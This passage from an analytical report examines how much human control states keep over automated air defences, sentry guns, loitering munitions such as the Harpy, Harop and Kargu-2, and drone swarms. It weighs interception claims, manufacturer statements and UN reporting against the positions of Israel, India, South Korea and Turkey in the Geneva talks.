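Iron Dome's computer determines which rockets threaten a populated area, but a person has to press the launch button, according to Lapidot (2016), who interviewed the commanders of Israel's air-defence battalions. Antebi (2018), in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, confirms that Israel requires human approval for each interception, even though the system fires at objects rather than people and could act on its own. The Geneva characterization is based on this ability to act without approval.

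Israel's practice is therefore stricter than its position in Geneva, where it says no rule of international law requires human control. It is also stricter than the American directive, which would allow a battery like this to fire under supervision.

The officer has under seven seconds to decide, according to the IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*. A lieutenant responsible for the Haifa region, identified as "O" in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, sometimes had three to five seconds. A lone rocket from 40 km away would leave much more time, so these short times probably reflect closer launches or salvoes.

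O described having real choices, because some threats need shooting down and others can fall where they will harm nobody. When an enemy drone came to collect intelligence, there was time to ask a superior for permission. But the Iron Dome battalion commander told Lapidot that the operator intercepts any target that meets the criteria for interception. On that account, the operator mostly checks that a rule written earlier by someone else applies.

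On 7 October 2023 another lieutenant, "N", commanded a battery near Gaza for four hours, during which Hamas fired about 3,000 rockets. That is one every five seconds on average, although other batteries handled some of them. N said, "It is all automatic in your head". An officer who approves shots at that pace is in the loop, but may contribute little more than a supervisor who lets the system fire on its own.

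Israeli defence officials told Lapidot that the 2014 war had vindicated the human role, because only one of hundreds of interceptions turned out to be unnecessary. But that could equally be because the computer was right nearly every time. To credit the officers, one would need to know how often they correctly refused a launch the computer proposed.

### What the interception rates measure

The interception figures for Iron Dome come from the army, the defence ministry and the manufacturer, and they don't all measure the same thing. In May 2021 the army reported an interception rate of about 90%. Janes' *Iron Dome sustains interception rate* explains that this covers only rockets that the system fired at because it judged them to be heading for protected areas. Militants had launched 4,070 rockets in ten days, and 610 of them fell inside Gaza. The army did not say how many it had intercepted.

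If Iron Dome fired at 1,500 rockets, a 90% interception rate would mean that 150 got through to places it was defending. Rockets that it wrongly classified as harmless would not count as failures, because it never fired at them.

Officers were still quoting an interception rate of about 90% in early 2024. In May 2026 Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes Iron Dome, claimed 98% or even 99% against the rockets of Hamas and Hezbollah, which had fired some 40,000 since October 2023. Scheer (2026) reports the speech in *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says*. Of every 1,000 rockets engaged, 100 get through at 90% and 10 at 99%. Upgrades may explain some of the improvement, but Steinitz was also promoting a product and gave no breakdown that anyone could check.

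Steinitz also said that Iran had fired about 1,500 ballistic missiles at Israel and that only "several dozens" had escaped interception. Much of this success was due to systems other than Iron Dome, which Janes describes as mainly a defence against rockets and drones. Israel's longer-range Arrow interceptors are built for ballistic missiles. The Israeli army put its interception rate for Iranian missiles at about 92% as of 27 March 2026, according to an analyst in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles*. At that rate, about 120 of the 1,500 missiles would have got through, although the army's figure covers only part of the fighting. The same analyst called the Israeli data "fragmentary" and said it was difficult to assess the defences' performance with confidence.

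The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* claims that Israel stopped over 99% of Iranian drones in the 2025 war, the highest official success rate. It credits both upgrades to Iron Dome and a multi-layered defence, so the figure does not measure the performance of any one weapon.

Even an accurate interception rate would not be enough to calculate how many lives Iron Dome has saved, because sirens and shelters also save people and many rockets are too inaccurate to hit anyone. By one estimate, the number of rockets fired for each death in Israel rose from about 100 in 2002 to 2,100 in 2008, before the first Iron Dome battery arrived in 2011.

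A high interception rate is good evidence that the radar, the computer and the interceptor work. It can't show whether the officer's approval helps, because a hit counts as a success whether or not an officer approved the launch.

### Lasers, tanks and ships

Israel has begun to supplement Iron Dome with Iron Beam, a laser that also destroys short-range threats. An interceptor may need many seconds to reach a rocket, whereas a laser beam arrives at once but must stay on the target long enough to damage it. If that takes less time than the interceptor's flight, the crew could use the time saved to check the screen for longer before firing, or to engage more targets without checking.

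Trophy is an Israeli active protection system, which sits on an armoured vehicle and destroys anti-tank missiles and rockets just before they hit. SIPRI found 17 systems of this type, all designed to carry out the whole interception on their own. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was fired from at least 400 metres away. Cutting the reaction time to half a millisecond reduces that distance to 10 metres. Nobody can approve a shot or usefully monitor it in that time, so the decision left to the crew is whether to switch Trophy on.

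The Israeli army lost far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its Merkava tanks had Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. This suggests that Trophy helped, though the wars and opponents were different. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014, but the US military was slow to buy such systems, partly because many fire explosive rounds that could hit civilians or soldiers walking beside the vehicle. A commander who expects infantry or civilians nearby has good reason to leave the system off, even though doing so leaves the tank exposed.

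Trophy can also work out where the shot came from, which helps the crew fire back. A purely defensive system may therefore supply the target for an attack seconds later. If Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly shuts down when the vehicle loses contact with its operator. Turkey, by contrast, asked in Geneva for the freedom to let a machine keep protecting itself when an enemy jams its link.

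Naval close-in guns fall between Iron Dome and Trophy. SIPRI assumes that crews normally run these guns automatically under supervision, because the guns are a ship's last defence, but it found too little information to compare navies' rules. The Phalanx can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, so it could fire 150 rounds if a supervisor took two seconds to notice a mistake and stop it.

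The speed limits in the Phalanx's software are therefore a more important safeguard than its supervisor. The gun ignores anything too slow or too fast, which protects most helicopters and gulls, but crews can adjust both limits by hand. The US Navy's Aegis system, which controls a warship's longer-range missiles, can be used for attack as well as defence, but crews reserve its fully automatic mode for use against anti-ship cruise missiles.

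### Networks that choose the gun

India's Akashteer is an army network, not a weapon. It combines data from many radars into one picture of the sky and passes it to guns and missile units. *Akashteer*, published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, credits the network with stopping every projectile Pakistan launched on the night of 9–10 May 2025, during the fighting India calls Operation Sindoor.

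That would be a better record than even Rafael claims for Iron Dome. But the government did not say how many missiles and drones came in or list the interceptions, so no interception rate can be calculated. It is also unclear how much Akashteer contributed. The trade magazine DefStrat calls the air force's command network, IACCS, the primary decision-making node in the operation, and counts just over 100 of a planned 455 Akashteer units by early 2025. Akashteer, the army's network, feeds into IACCS, as Newswav's *A year after Operation Sindoor, Integrated Air Command and Control System* explains, so both may have contributed to the same interceptions.

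According to the Press Information Bureau, Pakistan tried to hit military targets at 15 or more places on the night of 7–8 May, from Srinagar in the north to Bhuj near the Arabian Sea. A network was useful because no single radar could follow attacks across that area, and a battery warned by a distant radar has more time to decide.

It is harder to tell who decided to fire. The Indian government writes of "automated, real-time engagement decisions", and DefStrat of "automated weapons release permissions". Both phrases could mean that an officer cleared each target and the network only relayed the permission to the gun faster than voice radio could. They could also mean that the network itself gave permission whenever a track met certain rules. A human would be in the loop in the first case, but at most on the loop in the second.

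India's diplomats would presumably prefer the first reading, since their ambassador said in June 2026 that responsibility for using force cannot pass to machines. The press release fits the second better. It claims that Akashteer "sees, decides, and strikes" faster than anything else in the world. That may only be salesmanship, but no Indian delegate would describe a weapon that way in Geneva.

Turkey's Steel Dome network raises the same problem if it sends targets to guns in automatic mode. When a target comes from a radar 100 km away, the gun's crew may have nothing to check it against, so they would have no particular reason to stop the gun even though they could.

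Large networks can also spread a mistake. If a lone battery mistakes an airliner for a hostile aircraft, the airliner is in danger only within that battery's range, whereas a network sends the same mistake to every battery along the airliner's route. But a network can also compare several radars, and two radars are less likely to both make an error than one is to make it alone.

### When air defences hit the wrong target

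In the best-known accident, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. The ship's weapons were not firing automatically. According to SIPRI, its Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. But the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a fighter descending towards them.

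Hawley studied the two Patriot shootings of 2003. In each, the computer made the first mistake and people then failed to prevent the launch. Either better software or better training might have prevented both shootings.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that decades of automation in air defence have gradually reduced people's control over particular uses of force. It covers the Patriot shootings, Flight 655, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. It makes a strong case that having a person at the console does not guarantee good judgement. Flight 655 fits the argument about reduced control less well, because the ship's crew had full control and accurate information but used that control badly.

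It is harder to assign blame for Iron Dome's false alarms. Gross reports in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* that one night in March 2018, batteries in southern Israel launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions, perhaps in the belief that the gunfire had been aimed at Israel. In November 2015, a recently upgraded battery had also fired one interceptor after gunfire inside Gaza, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

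The head of Israel's air defences, Tzvika Haimovitch, said in 2018 that neither human nor technical error had triggered Iron Dome. The army had made the system more sensitive because of tension on the border. "We had five seconds to decide," he added, according to Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*.

Haimovitch's explanation is reasonable. A sensitive setting misses fewer rockets but produces more false alarms, and a commander who protects towns will accept some wasted interceptors. The incident still raises doubts about human approval as a safeguard. If the usual procedure applied, people approved about 20 launches against bullets. In five seconds they could do little except trust the screen, so the earlier decision about sensitivity mattered more than their approval.

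India had a worse accident in February 2019, when its air defences shot down one of its own helicopters. Akashteer cannot have been responsible, because it entered service only in 2024. The Indian government says Akashteer makes friendly fire less likely by showing all three services the same picture. That is plausible where a battery would otherwise not know that a friendly aircraft was nearby. A shared picture would help much less if a crew misread correct information, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

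### Guns that guard a border

Sentry guns use the same sequence against people. SIPRI found only three models in 2017, two from South Korea and one from Israel. Their cameras detect heat and movement, but none of the three models can distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

The most disputed system is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin, a Samsung subsidiary, developed in 2006 for the border between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a machine gun with a range of 800 metres and sensors that can spot a person about two miles away by day and one mile by night. The SGR-A1 can call out a warning and recognise raised hands as surrender.

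Velez-Green thought the gun could probably also fire by itself under supervision. Part of the evidence was a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's design team that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green took "should" to imply that the robot was able to make that decision. One word is weak evidence, but a university report for the US Navy and several news organisations also described an autonomous function.

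Samsung denied that the gun had an automatic mode. The company said in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically at people they detected. Samsung also called the gun a "remote controlled system" in its sales literature, according to IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*. Velez-Green accepted that the matter was uncertain, but pointed out that after so much bad publicity, both the company and the government would have found it hard to admit to an automatic mode. Experts cited by TribLive also raised the possibility that an operator could hack the gun to let it make its own decisions.

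South Korean army officials told the Yonhap news agency in 2010 that the robot could detect, warn and provide suppressive fire, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010). They did not say who would order it to fire. SIPRI reports that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander, which suggests that the army meant for a person to decide whether to fire.

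It is unclear where the SGR-A1 served. Yonhap reported a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the strip that separates the two Koreas. SIPRI says South Korea never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. A trial may not count as fielding, but a report of guns at a particular post is better evidence than an inference from the armistice terms. The army also tried the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2017 SIPRI listed it as retired, and its status since then is uncertain.

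Velez-Green defended such guns, arguing that they make war less likely because an enemy is less tempted to invade if the guns can stop a surprise attack. Waves of attackers might overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. The DMZ also has no civilian population, so Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat anyone in it as an enemy.

The argument about speed is much weaker for sentry guns than for missiles. Someone running at five metres a second needs 160 seconds to cross the gun's full range, and more than ten minutes to reach the gun from two miles away, so one operator has ample time to look at one intruder. Time is short only in a mass assault or against a sniper who is already shooting, and a state could reserve an automatic mode for those cases.

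Treating everyone in the DMZ as an enemy is also risky. Most North Korean refugees leave through China, according to Velez-Green, but some may cross the DMZ. A refugee who crosses at night, frightened and carrying a bag, might not raise both hands on command. Velez-Green admits that a supervisor who shuts the gun down after a mistake would probably be too late to save its first victims.

The second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, definitely had an automatic mode. Its maker, DODAAM, first designed it to do everything by itself, including questioning people through a loudspeaker. Customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes: a human approves each shot, supervises the gun, or takes no part. In the first mode, the operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The buyers, reportedly Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, use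 it to guard air bases and other important sites. DODAAM told a journalist that every user had chosen the mode with human approval.

So the customers wanted more human control than the engineers had given them, though no treaty required it. Israel made the same choice with its Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border. The guns alert an operator, who can speak to the person on the screen before deciding whether to shoot.

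These choices are easy to reverse. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the maker can change most of the Super aEgis II's safety features at a customer's request, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in automatic mode. The "intruders" its operators see are usually animals. A guard can quickly recognise a stray goat or the farmer looking for it. In automatic mode, the gun would detect a warm, moving, person-sized shape but could not tell a farmer from a soldier.

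## Loitering munitions used for defence and attack

The radar-hunting drone in the earlier examples is invented, but it closely resembles the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). The Harpy attacks other countries' air defences, and India, South Korea and Turkey have all reportedly bought it.

### How the Harpy finds a radar

The Harpy weighs 114 kg and looks like a cross between a missile and a small aircraft. Its users choose a search area and the radio frequencies to look for, and launch it from a canister on a truck or ship. It then circles over the area for up to nine hours. If its seeker picks up one of those frequencies, it homes in on the source and explodes. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, note that it can do this without immediate supervision. IAI advertises that users can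 launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". At launch, users know what kind of radar it will hit, but not which one or when.

The Harpy needs to wait because air-defence crews often switch off their radars to hide their position. A crew that keeps its radar off may survive but can't see approaching aircraft, so the Harpy can suppress air defences without hitting anything.

A radar signal is a fairly good target profile. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child in the street does not carry a high-powered radar, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the article that quotes him. But airports and merchant ships use radars too, so the profile's reliability depends heavily on the frequencies and the search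 area. The seeker also can't detect whether an ambulance has parked beside the radar since launch. Unlike an incoming missile, a radar usually has a crew nearby, so a weapon aimed at it may well kill people.

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) claims that the weapon "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" radars, and calls it "fully autonomous and independent". In March 2025, Israel's diplomats had asked for a definition limited to weapons that "independently" identify and select their targets. The Harpy, as IAI describes it, would meet even that definition, which is awkward for the diplomats. India's tests would exclude the Harpy because it is an uncrewed vehicle designed for use against radars.

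According to Antebi, Israel told the GGE in April 2018 that it is wrong to describe weapons as making decisions by themselves. In Israel's view, people make the decisions when they develop a weapon and plan its use. This fairly describes how a Harpy's users choose its frequencies and search area. But they do not choose the particular radar it attacks, which is why the Harpy falls within paragraph 25 of the Geneva text.

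### Four owners of one weapon

Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy. Antebi, citing foreign sources, names India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers of the Harpy and its successor, the Harop. IAI mentions only "several Air Forces". The evidence for sales to these three countries is therefore mostly trade-press and think-tank reporting, without official delivery records, though both lists include all three.

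All four states have reportedly owned the Harpy, a weapon that selects its own targets over enemy territory. The original Harpy was a fire-and-forget weapon, so its owner could not have an officer approve every strike, as the owner of an Iron Dome battery can. IAI later developed a data link that lets an operator designate targets remotely, but it is unclear which customers received it.

The four governments therefore have an interest in protecting more than their missile defences at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. An exemption for air defences would not cover Israel's Harpy loitering munition.

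### Protecting aircraft over enemy territory

The Harpy's role is what armed forces call the suppression of enemy air defences. On its sales page, IAI describes the result as "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace", meaning safe for the attacker's aircraft, and calls the targets "defensive systems".

Destroying a radar on enemy territory can sometimes be defence in the ordinary sense. An air-defence battery with a range of 250 km can threaten aircraft deep inside a neighbouring country, and during a war that country might destroy the battery's radar so that its aircraft can fly safely in its own airspace.

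More often, the aircraft that need protection are on their way to bomb something. Destroying the radar defends the pilots, but it also exposes whatever the battery was guarding.

Speed is also a weaker argument for autonomy here than in missile defence. An IAI executive said the company designed a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. That may be too short for an operator to approve an attack. But a delay usually means only a missed radar, which may well switch on again, whereas a ship that waits too long to fire at a missile may sink.

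Libya's civil war shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. In early 2020 Turkey was supporting the government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's forces, which had attacked the city in April 2019. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported that Turkish frigates and anti-aircraft guns could put a "mobile air defence bubble" around the government's ground units. These weapons protected the troops from aircraft and so helped them attack. Armed drones and loitering munitions defeated Haftar's Russian-made Pantsir air defences, leaving his units with "no real protection from remote air attacks".

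### The Harop and its camera

The Harop was developed from the Harpy, and Turkey became its first buyer in 2005, according to DIMSE, an online database of Israeli arms exports. It can home in on radars by itself, or an operator can guide it by camera. If it finds nothing to attack, it can fly back and land.

The Harop's camera gives people more control over each strike, but it also widens the range of targets. A radar seeker can find only things that emit radar signals, whereas an operator can use the camera to steer a Harop into a truck, a trench or a building.

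Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. Antebi cites reports that one killed seven people, whom Armenian official sources called volunteers. Some commentators considered them the first victims of a "killer robot", but she adds that nobody knows whether the Harop was operating autonomously. DIMSE, apparently describing the same strike, reports that a Harop "supposedly" hit a bus full of soldiers. The Harop is descended from a radar-hunting weapon, but buses don't normally emit radar signals, so an operator probably guided it to the bus, in which case the killing was not autonomous.

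Azerbaijan used Harops extensively again in the 2020 war. DIMSE describes a video published in April 2021 of a Harop diving at an Armenian outpost at over 250 miles an hour. At that speed, it covers the last 500 metres in under five seconds, which leaves an operator little time to notice a civilian and break off the attack. The video is good evidence that the weapon hit its target, but not of who or what selected that target.

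The evidence from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 comes mainly from the two governments. On 8 May, India's defence ministry said its forces had targeted air-defence radars and systems in several parts of Pakistan and had neutralised one at Lahore, but it did not name the weapon. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops, and that the drones had killed a civilian and wounded four soldiers. Both governments had reason to exaggerate their successes. Neither statement established whether the Harops found radars by themselves or operators guided them.

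### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Two sentences in the UN panel's report made it famous in 2021 as possibly the first autonomous weapon to hunt people.

The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

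These sentences do not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked anyone by itself. The first does not specify which weapons hit which targets, and the second describes how the munitions were programmed, not a particular strike. The panel did not identify a victim of the Kargu-2 or the place and date of an attack. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dates the weapon's likely use to March 2020, but the panel wrote only that the hunting followed an offensive announced on 27 March. The panel listed the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May.

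Some press coverage also misread what the panel wrote about casualties. The Verge article in Rešlová's case study says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drone attacks, but the panel wrote that the Pantsir air-defence systems suffered them. People may well have died in those systems or in the convoys, but the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

The sourcing for the claim about programming is hard to check. Aviation Week's *UN*, a news article on the report, traces the claim to a single confidential source. The relevant footnote comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about jamming Haftar's drones, so it may support only that sentence. Another footnote lists the sources for the whole section, including confidential military sources, UN reporting, published research and social media, but an outsider cannot tell which of them supports the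 claim.

The panel found that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the arms embargo. It also listed a Harpy on the government's side, identified in April 2020, without naming the state responsible for the transfer. Turkey is an obvious suspect because it was the government's main supplier and reportedly owns the Harpy, but this does not prove that Turkey supplied it.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the weapon had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an attack depended on "a manual operator pressing a button", according to The EurAsian Times. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkey could field an autonomous attack capability but that its forces had a clear procedure for the final order. He added that Turkish forces never engaged a target they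 could not identify with complete certainty, although no army can guarantee this.

STM had encouraged the suspicion with its own marketing. According to PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021), the company advertised that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". In that case a person picks the spot, much as with an ordinary guided missile. But STM also advertised on-board machine learning for use against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", which involves much more autonomy if the software can select the person.

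The panel and the company could both be right, since a weapon can have an autonomous mode that nobody used. Kallenborn thinks the panel's wording "heavily implies" autonomous use. The evidence better fits the view of Jack McDonald of King's College London, who thinks the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that outsiders don't know whether it was.

Better evidence may never appear. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as one with an operator, and that even taking the weapon apart may not show what it can do. This is a problem for any rule about autonomous weapons. A capability test at least removes the need to reconstruct each strike, but someone still has to establish what the weapon can do.

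### Four tests, four cases

The table applies the tests of purpose, target, place and who started the engagement to these cases. The Libya entry is based on the assumption that a Kargu-2 did attack Haftar's retreating forces.

| Would it count as defensive? | Harpy sent ahead of an air raid | Harop and the bus, 2016 | Harops over Pakistan, 2025 | Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the design | If its owner says so | If its owner says so | If its owner says so | If its owner says so |
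| Type of target | Only if any object qualifies | No | For radars, only if any object qualifies | No for troops |
| Place | No | Disputed | No | Yes, for the Libyan government |
| Who started the engagement | Depends on the war | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, counting from April 2019 |

The Libyan campaign in which the Kargu-2 was used passes two of the tests. Libya's government could call the whole campaign defensive because it was fighting in its own country against forces that had attacked its capital. The targets, however, were retreating. The law of war generally allows attacks on retreating soldiers who have not surrendered and are not too badly wounded to fight, but such soldiers seldom have to be stopped within seconds, so the usual case for automatic defence hardly applies.

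The Harpy has a much narrower target profile, but it fails a test based on where a weapon is used because it is designed to operate over enemy territory. A treaty that relied on that test would accept the Kargu-2 in Libya and restrict the Harpy. A treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people would do the reverse, which seems the better result.

Whether a strike counts as defence can depend on whose territory is involved and how far back one traces the conflict. Most governments recognised Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenian forces had held it for more than 20 years, so both sides could claim to be defending it. In 2025, India called its strikes on Pakistani air defences a response to Pakistani attacks the night before. Pakistan considered its own actions a response to Indian strikes on 7 May, which India had justified as a response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir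 in April.

The Harop's results also vary with its target. Whether it is defensive depends on the strike, which the buyer decides on long after the sale.

### Exports and promises of human control

Israel exported more loitering munitions than any other country between 1995 and 2023, according to a think-tank dataset reported in JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*. The dataset lists 22 transfers from Israel, 17 from Iran, 6 from the United States and 4 from Poland. Demand grew after Azerbaijan's success in 2020. In 2021, IAI announced three contracts with unnamed customers, together worth more than $100 million, which included land and naval versions of the Harop. Turkey also exports loitering munitions. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025), an entry in a database of AI hazards, records reports of a second foreign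 sale of the Kargu.

Most newer models do not target radars. Watts and Bode classify only 3 of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue as anti-radar weapons, and 13 as anti-personnel weapons. These 13 include Turkey's Kargu-2 and Alpagu and several Israeli models, such as the Hero-30 and the Spike Firefly. South Korea has its own small munitions, including the Black Knight, unveiled in 2019 and listed in the Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023).

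Manufacturers promise more human control over these newer weapons than over the Harpy. Watts and Bode's companion report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, finds that manufacturers generally say an operator must authorise each strike, watch it through a two-way link and be able to call it off. Antebi likewise writes that most Israeli loitering munitions need a person to select the target and decide to attack. This is encouraging, because human approval matters most when the target is a person. But manufacturers' descriptions don't show how armies use the weapons.

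IAI's Mini Harpy combines the Harpy's radar seeker with a camera. IAI promises operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage", according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. Watts and Bode cite another description, in which the weapon attacks radars "fully autonomously" and needs human guidance only against targets that emit nothing. The two descriptions are compatible if the operator can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. Stopping an attack requires a working link, which an enemy may be able to jam.

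After selling a loitering munition, the exporter has little say over which targets the buyer uses it against. Israel sold Harpys, which seek out radars, to China in 1995, and observers spotted them in a Chinese exercise in 2002. When China sent them back for an upgrade in 2004, the United States demanded that Israel keep them. According to DIMSE, Israel returned them without the upgrade.

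## Swarms and defences against them

An army that buys hundreds of attack drones soon runs short of people to fly them. A swarm is one solution, because the drones coordinate with one another and a single operator directs the group. Air-defence crews who may face swarms can now argue for automatic fire because of the number of targets as well as their speed.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

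When 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria on one night in January 2018, some newspapers called it the first swarm attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* called it a loose formation, because the drones in a swarm communicate with each other. If one drone in a swarm crashes, another can take over its job, whereas drones that are only launched together fly on to their own targets.

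Suppose 20 drones search a valley for artillery. One detects what looks like a gun and sends its position to the rest. Two nearby drones look from other angles, a drone with a warhead moves closer, and the remaining 16 spread out to cover the gap. The drones share sensor data and divide the work, and they can keep doing both if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

A swarm can do more than any of its members, and it needs no central controller (Europhysics News, 2026). Information can spread through it in three ways, each with a weakness. Radio messages are fast, but they can saturate the network if many drones transmit at once. Observing neighbouring drones uses few resources but is ambiguous, since a sharp turn could mean a target or a gust of wind. A shared map is efficient, but it can mislead the whole swarm if, for example, a gun marked on it has left and a tractor has parked in its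 place.

Some swarms have leaders that the other drones follow. European Security & Defence's *Countering the Swarm* (2022) describes human controllers mainly as supervisors who step in only when needed. UNIDIR (2020) warned that few studies had examined how people can command machines whose collective behaviour arises from how they interact with each other. Swarms are also harder to test than single drones, because 20 drones that each pass a test alone may still behave badly together.

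### One operator, 100 drones, two minutes

Suppose one operator supervises 100 attack drones, each of which has found a target and will strike it within two minutes. The operator has an average of 1.2 seconds to check each target. If a proper check takes five seconds, the operator can check only 24 targets, and the rule in force determines what happens to the other 76.

| Rule | Targets checked | Strikes nobody checked |
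|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve each strike | 24 | None, because 76 drones wait |
| Operator can veto each strike | 24 | 76 |
| Operator approves ten groups of ten | 100, for 1.2 seconds each | None on paper |

Now suppose that three of the 100 targets are civilian vehicles and the operator picks 24 targets to check at random. The chance of seeing none of the three is

(76 × 75 × 74) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 43%

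and the chance of seeing all three is about 1%. With a veto, then, the swarm would hit at least one civilian vehicle almost 99% of the time, even if the operator never misjudged a target on the screen.

Software can improve these odds by showing the operator its lowest-confidence classifications first. If the three vehicles are among the first 24, the operator will see them all. But if the software classifies a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, the bus will be at the bottom of the list.

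An attacker can usually wait while an operator checks each target. Checking 100 targets at five seconds each takes eight minutes and 20 seconds, and many attack drones can circle for that long. Waiting doesn't work if the enemy jams the link, because the operator can then neither approve nor veto anything. The designers must decide beforehand whether the drones then return or continue the attack, and the ability to continue without a link is one of the main reasons to buy a swarm.

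### What the four states have

India has published the most about its plans. Its forces already have swarm drones from two Indian companies, NewSpace and Raphe mPhibr, for surveillance and targeting, according to *Indian Drone Ecosystem* (Desai, 2026). Desai, an Indian army brigadier, adds that Indian-made drones contain very few Indian components.

In July 2026 DRDO, India's military research organisation, was looking for a company to build a swarm of 50 drones controlled by one operator. Rana (2026) describes the requirements in *Post-Sindoor, DRDO eyes jam-proof desi swarm with 50 drones, one operator*. A "master" drone must receive commands from the ground and coordinate at least 49 others in a seven-by-seven grid. They must fly no more than 50 centimetres apart, hold position to within five centimetres in strong wind, and correct errors in about half a second. DRDO wants a working prototype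 within 12 months.

This is closer to formation flying than to the search of the valley. The grid would be only a few metres across, so one warhead might destroy most of it, and losing the master drone could disable the rest unless another can replace it. DRDO did not specify the payload, so it is unclear from the tender whether the formation is for attack. The 50 drones could each carry up to two kilograms of cameras, jammers or explosives, or 100 kilograms in total.

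The Indian army's April 2026 technology roadmap covers 30 types of drones and loitering munitions in nearly 80 variants, according to ThePrint's *Army unveils technology roadmap for unmanned aerial systems, loitering munitions* (2026). An events company's summary of the roadmap, *Indian Army unveils comprehensive UAS and loitering munitions technology roadmap* (Overell, 2026), lists swarms for surveillance and strikes, drones that intercept other drones, and drones for use against swarms.

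It also lists "swarm drones employed as smart mines". Presumably these would land and wait for a target. *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS* (Madhavan, 2025) argues that the ability to loiter for long periods increases the risk of misidentifying targets. A drone on the ground could wait much longer than one in the air. The CCW's protocol on mines, which India has joined, requires states to record where they lay mines, which would be difficult if the mines could fly to new positions.

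In August 2026 the Indian army ordered 840 long-range attack drones for 1,577 crore rupees (15.77 billion), according to Business Today's *Indian Army signs ₹1,577 crore drone contracts With Tata, Nibe* (2026). The drones are meant to strike artillery and other targets deep across the border despite heavy jamming. This purchase, India's largest recent one, is not described as a swarm, and the drones' resistance to jamming does not mean that they coordinate with each other.

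The Israeli and foreign press reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used a drone swarm in Gaza that May to find, identify and attack Hamas fighters. Many people consider this the first use of a swarm in war. Later reports described a paratroop company that had flown more than 30 swarm missions and passed targets to mortars and other weapons.

The reports are good evidence that an Israeli unit used coordinated drones, but they do not establish who chose the targets. If drones found a rocket team and an officer then ordered mortar fire, the swarm did reconnaissance and a person selected the target. The Israeli company Elbit Systems has since marketed Legion-X, which lets operators direct mixed groups of air and ground robots, but the advertising does not show how the army uses the system.

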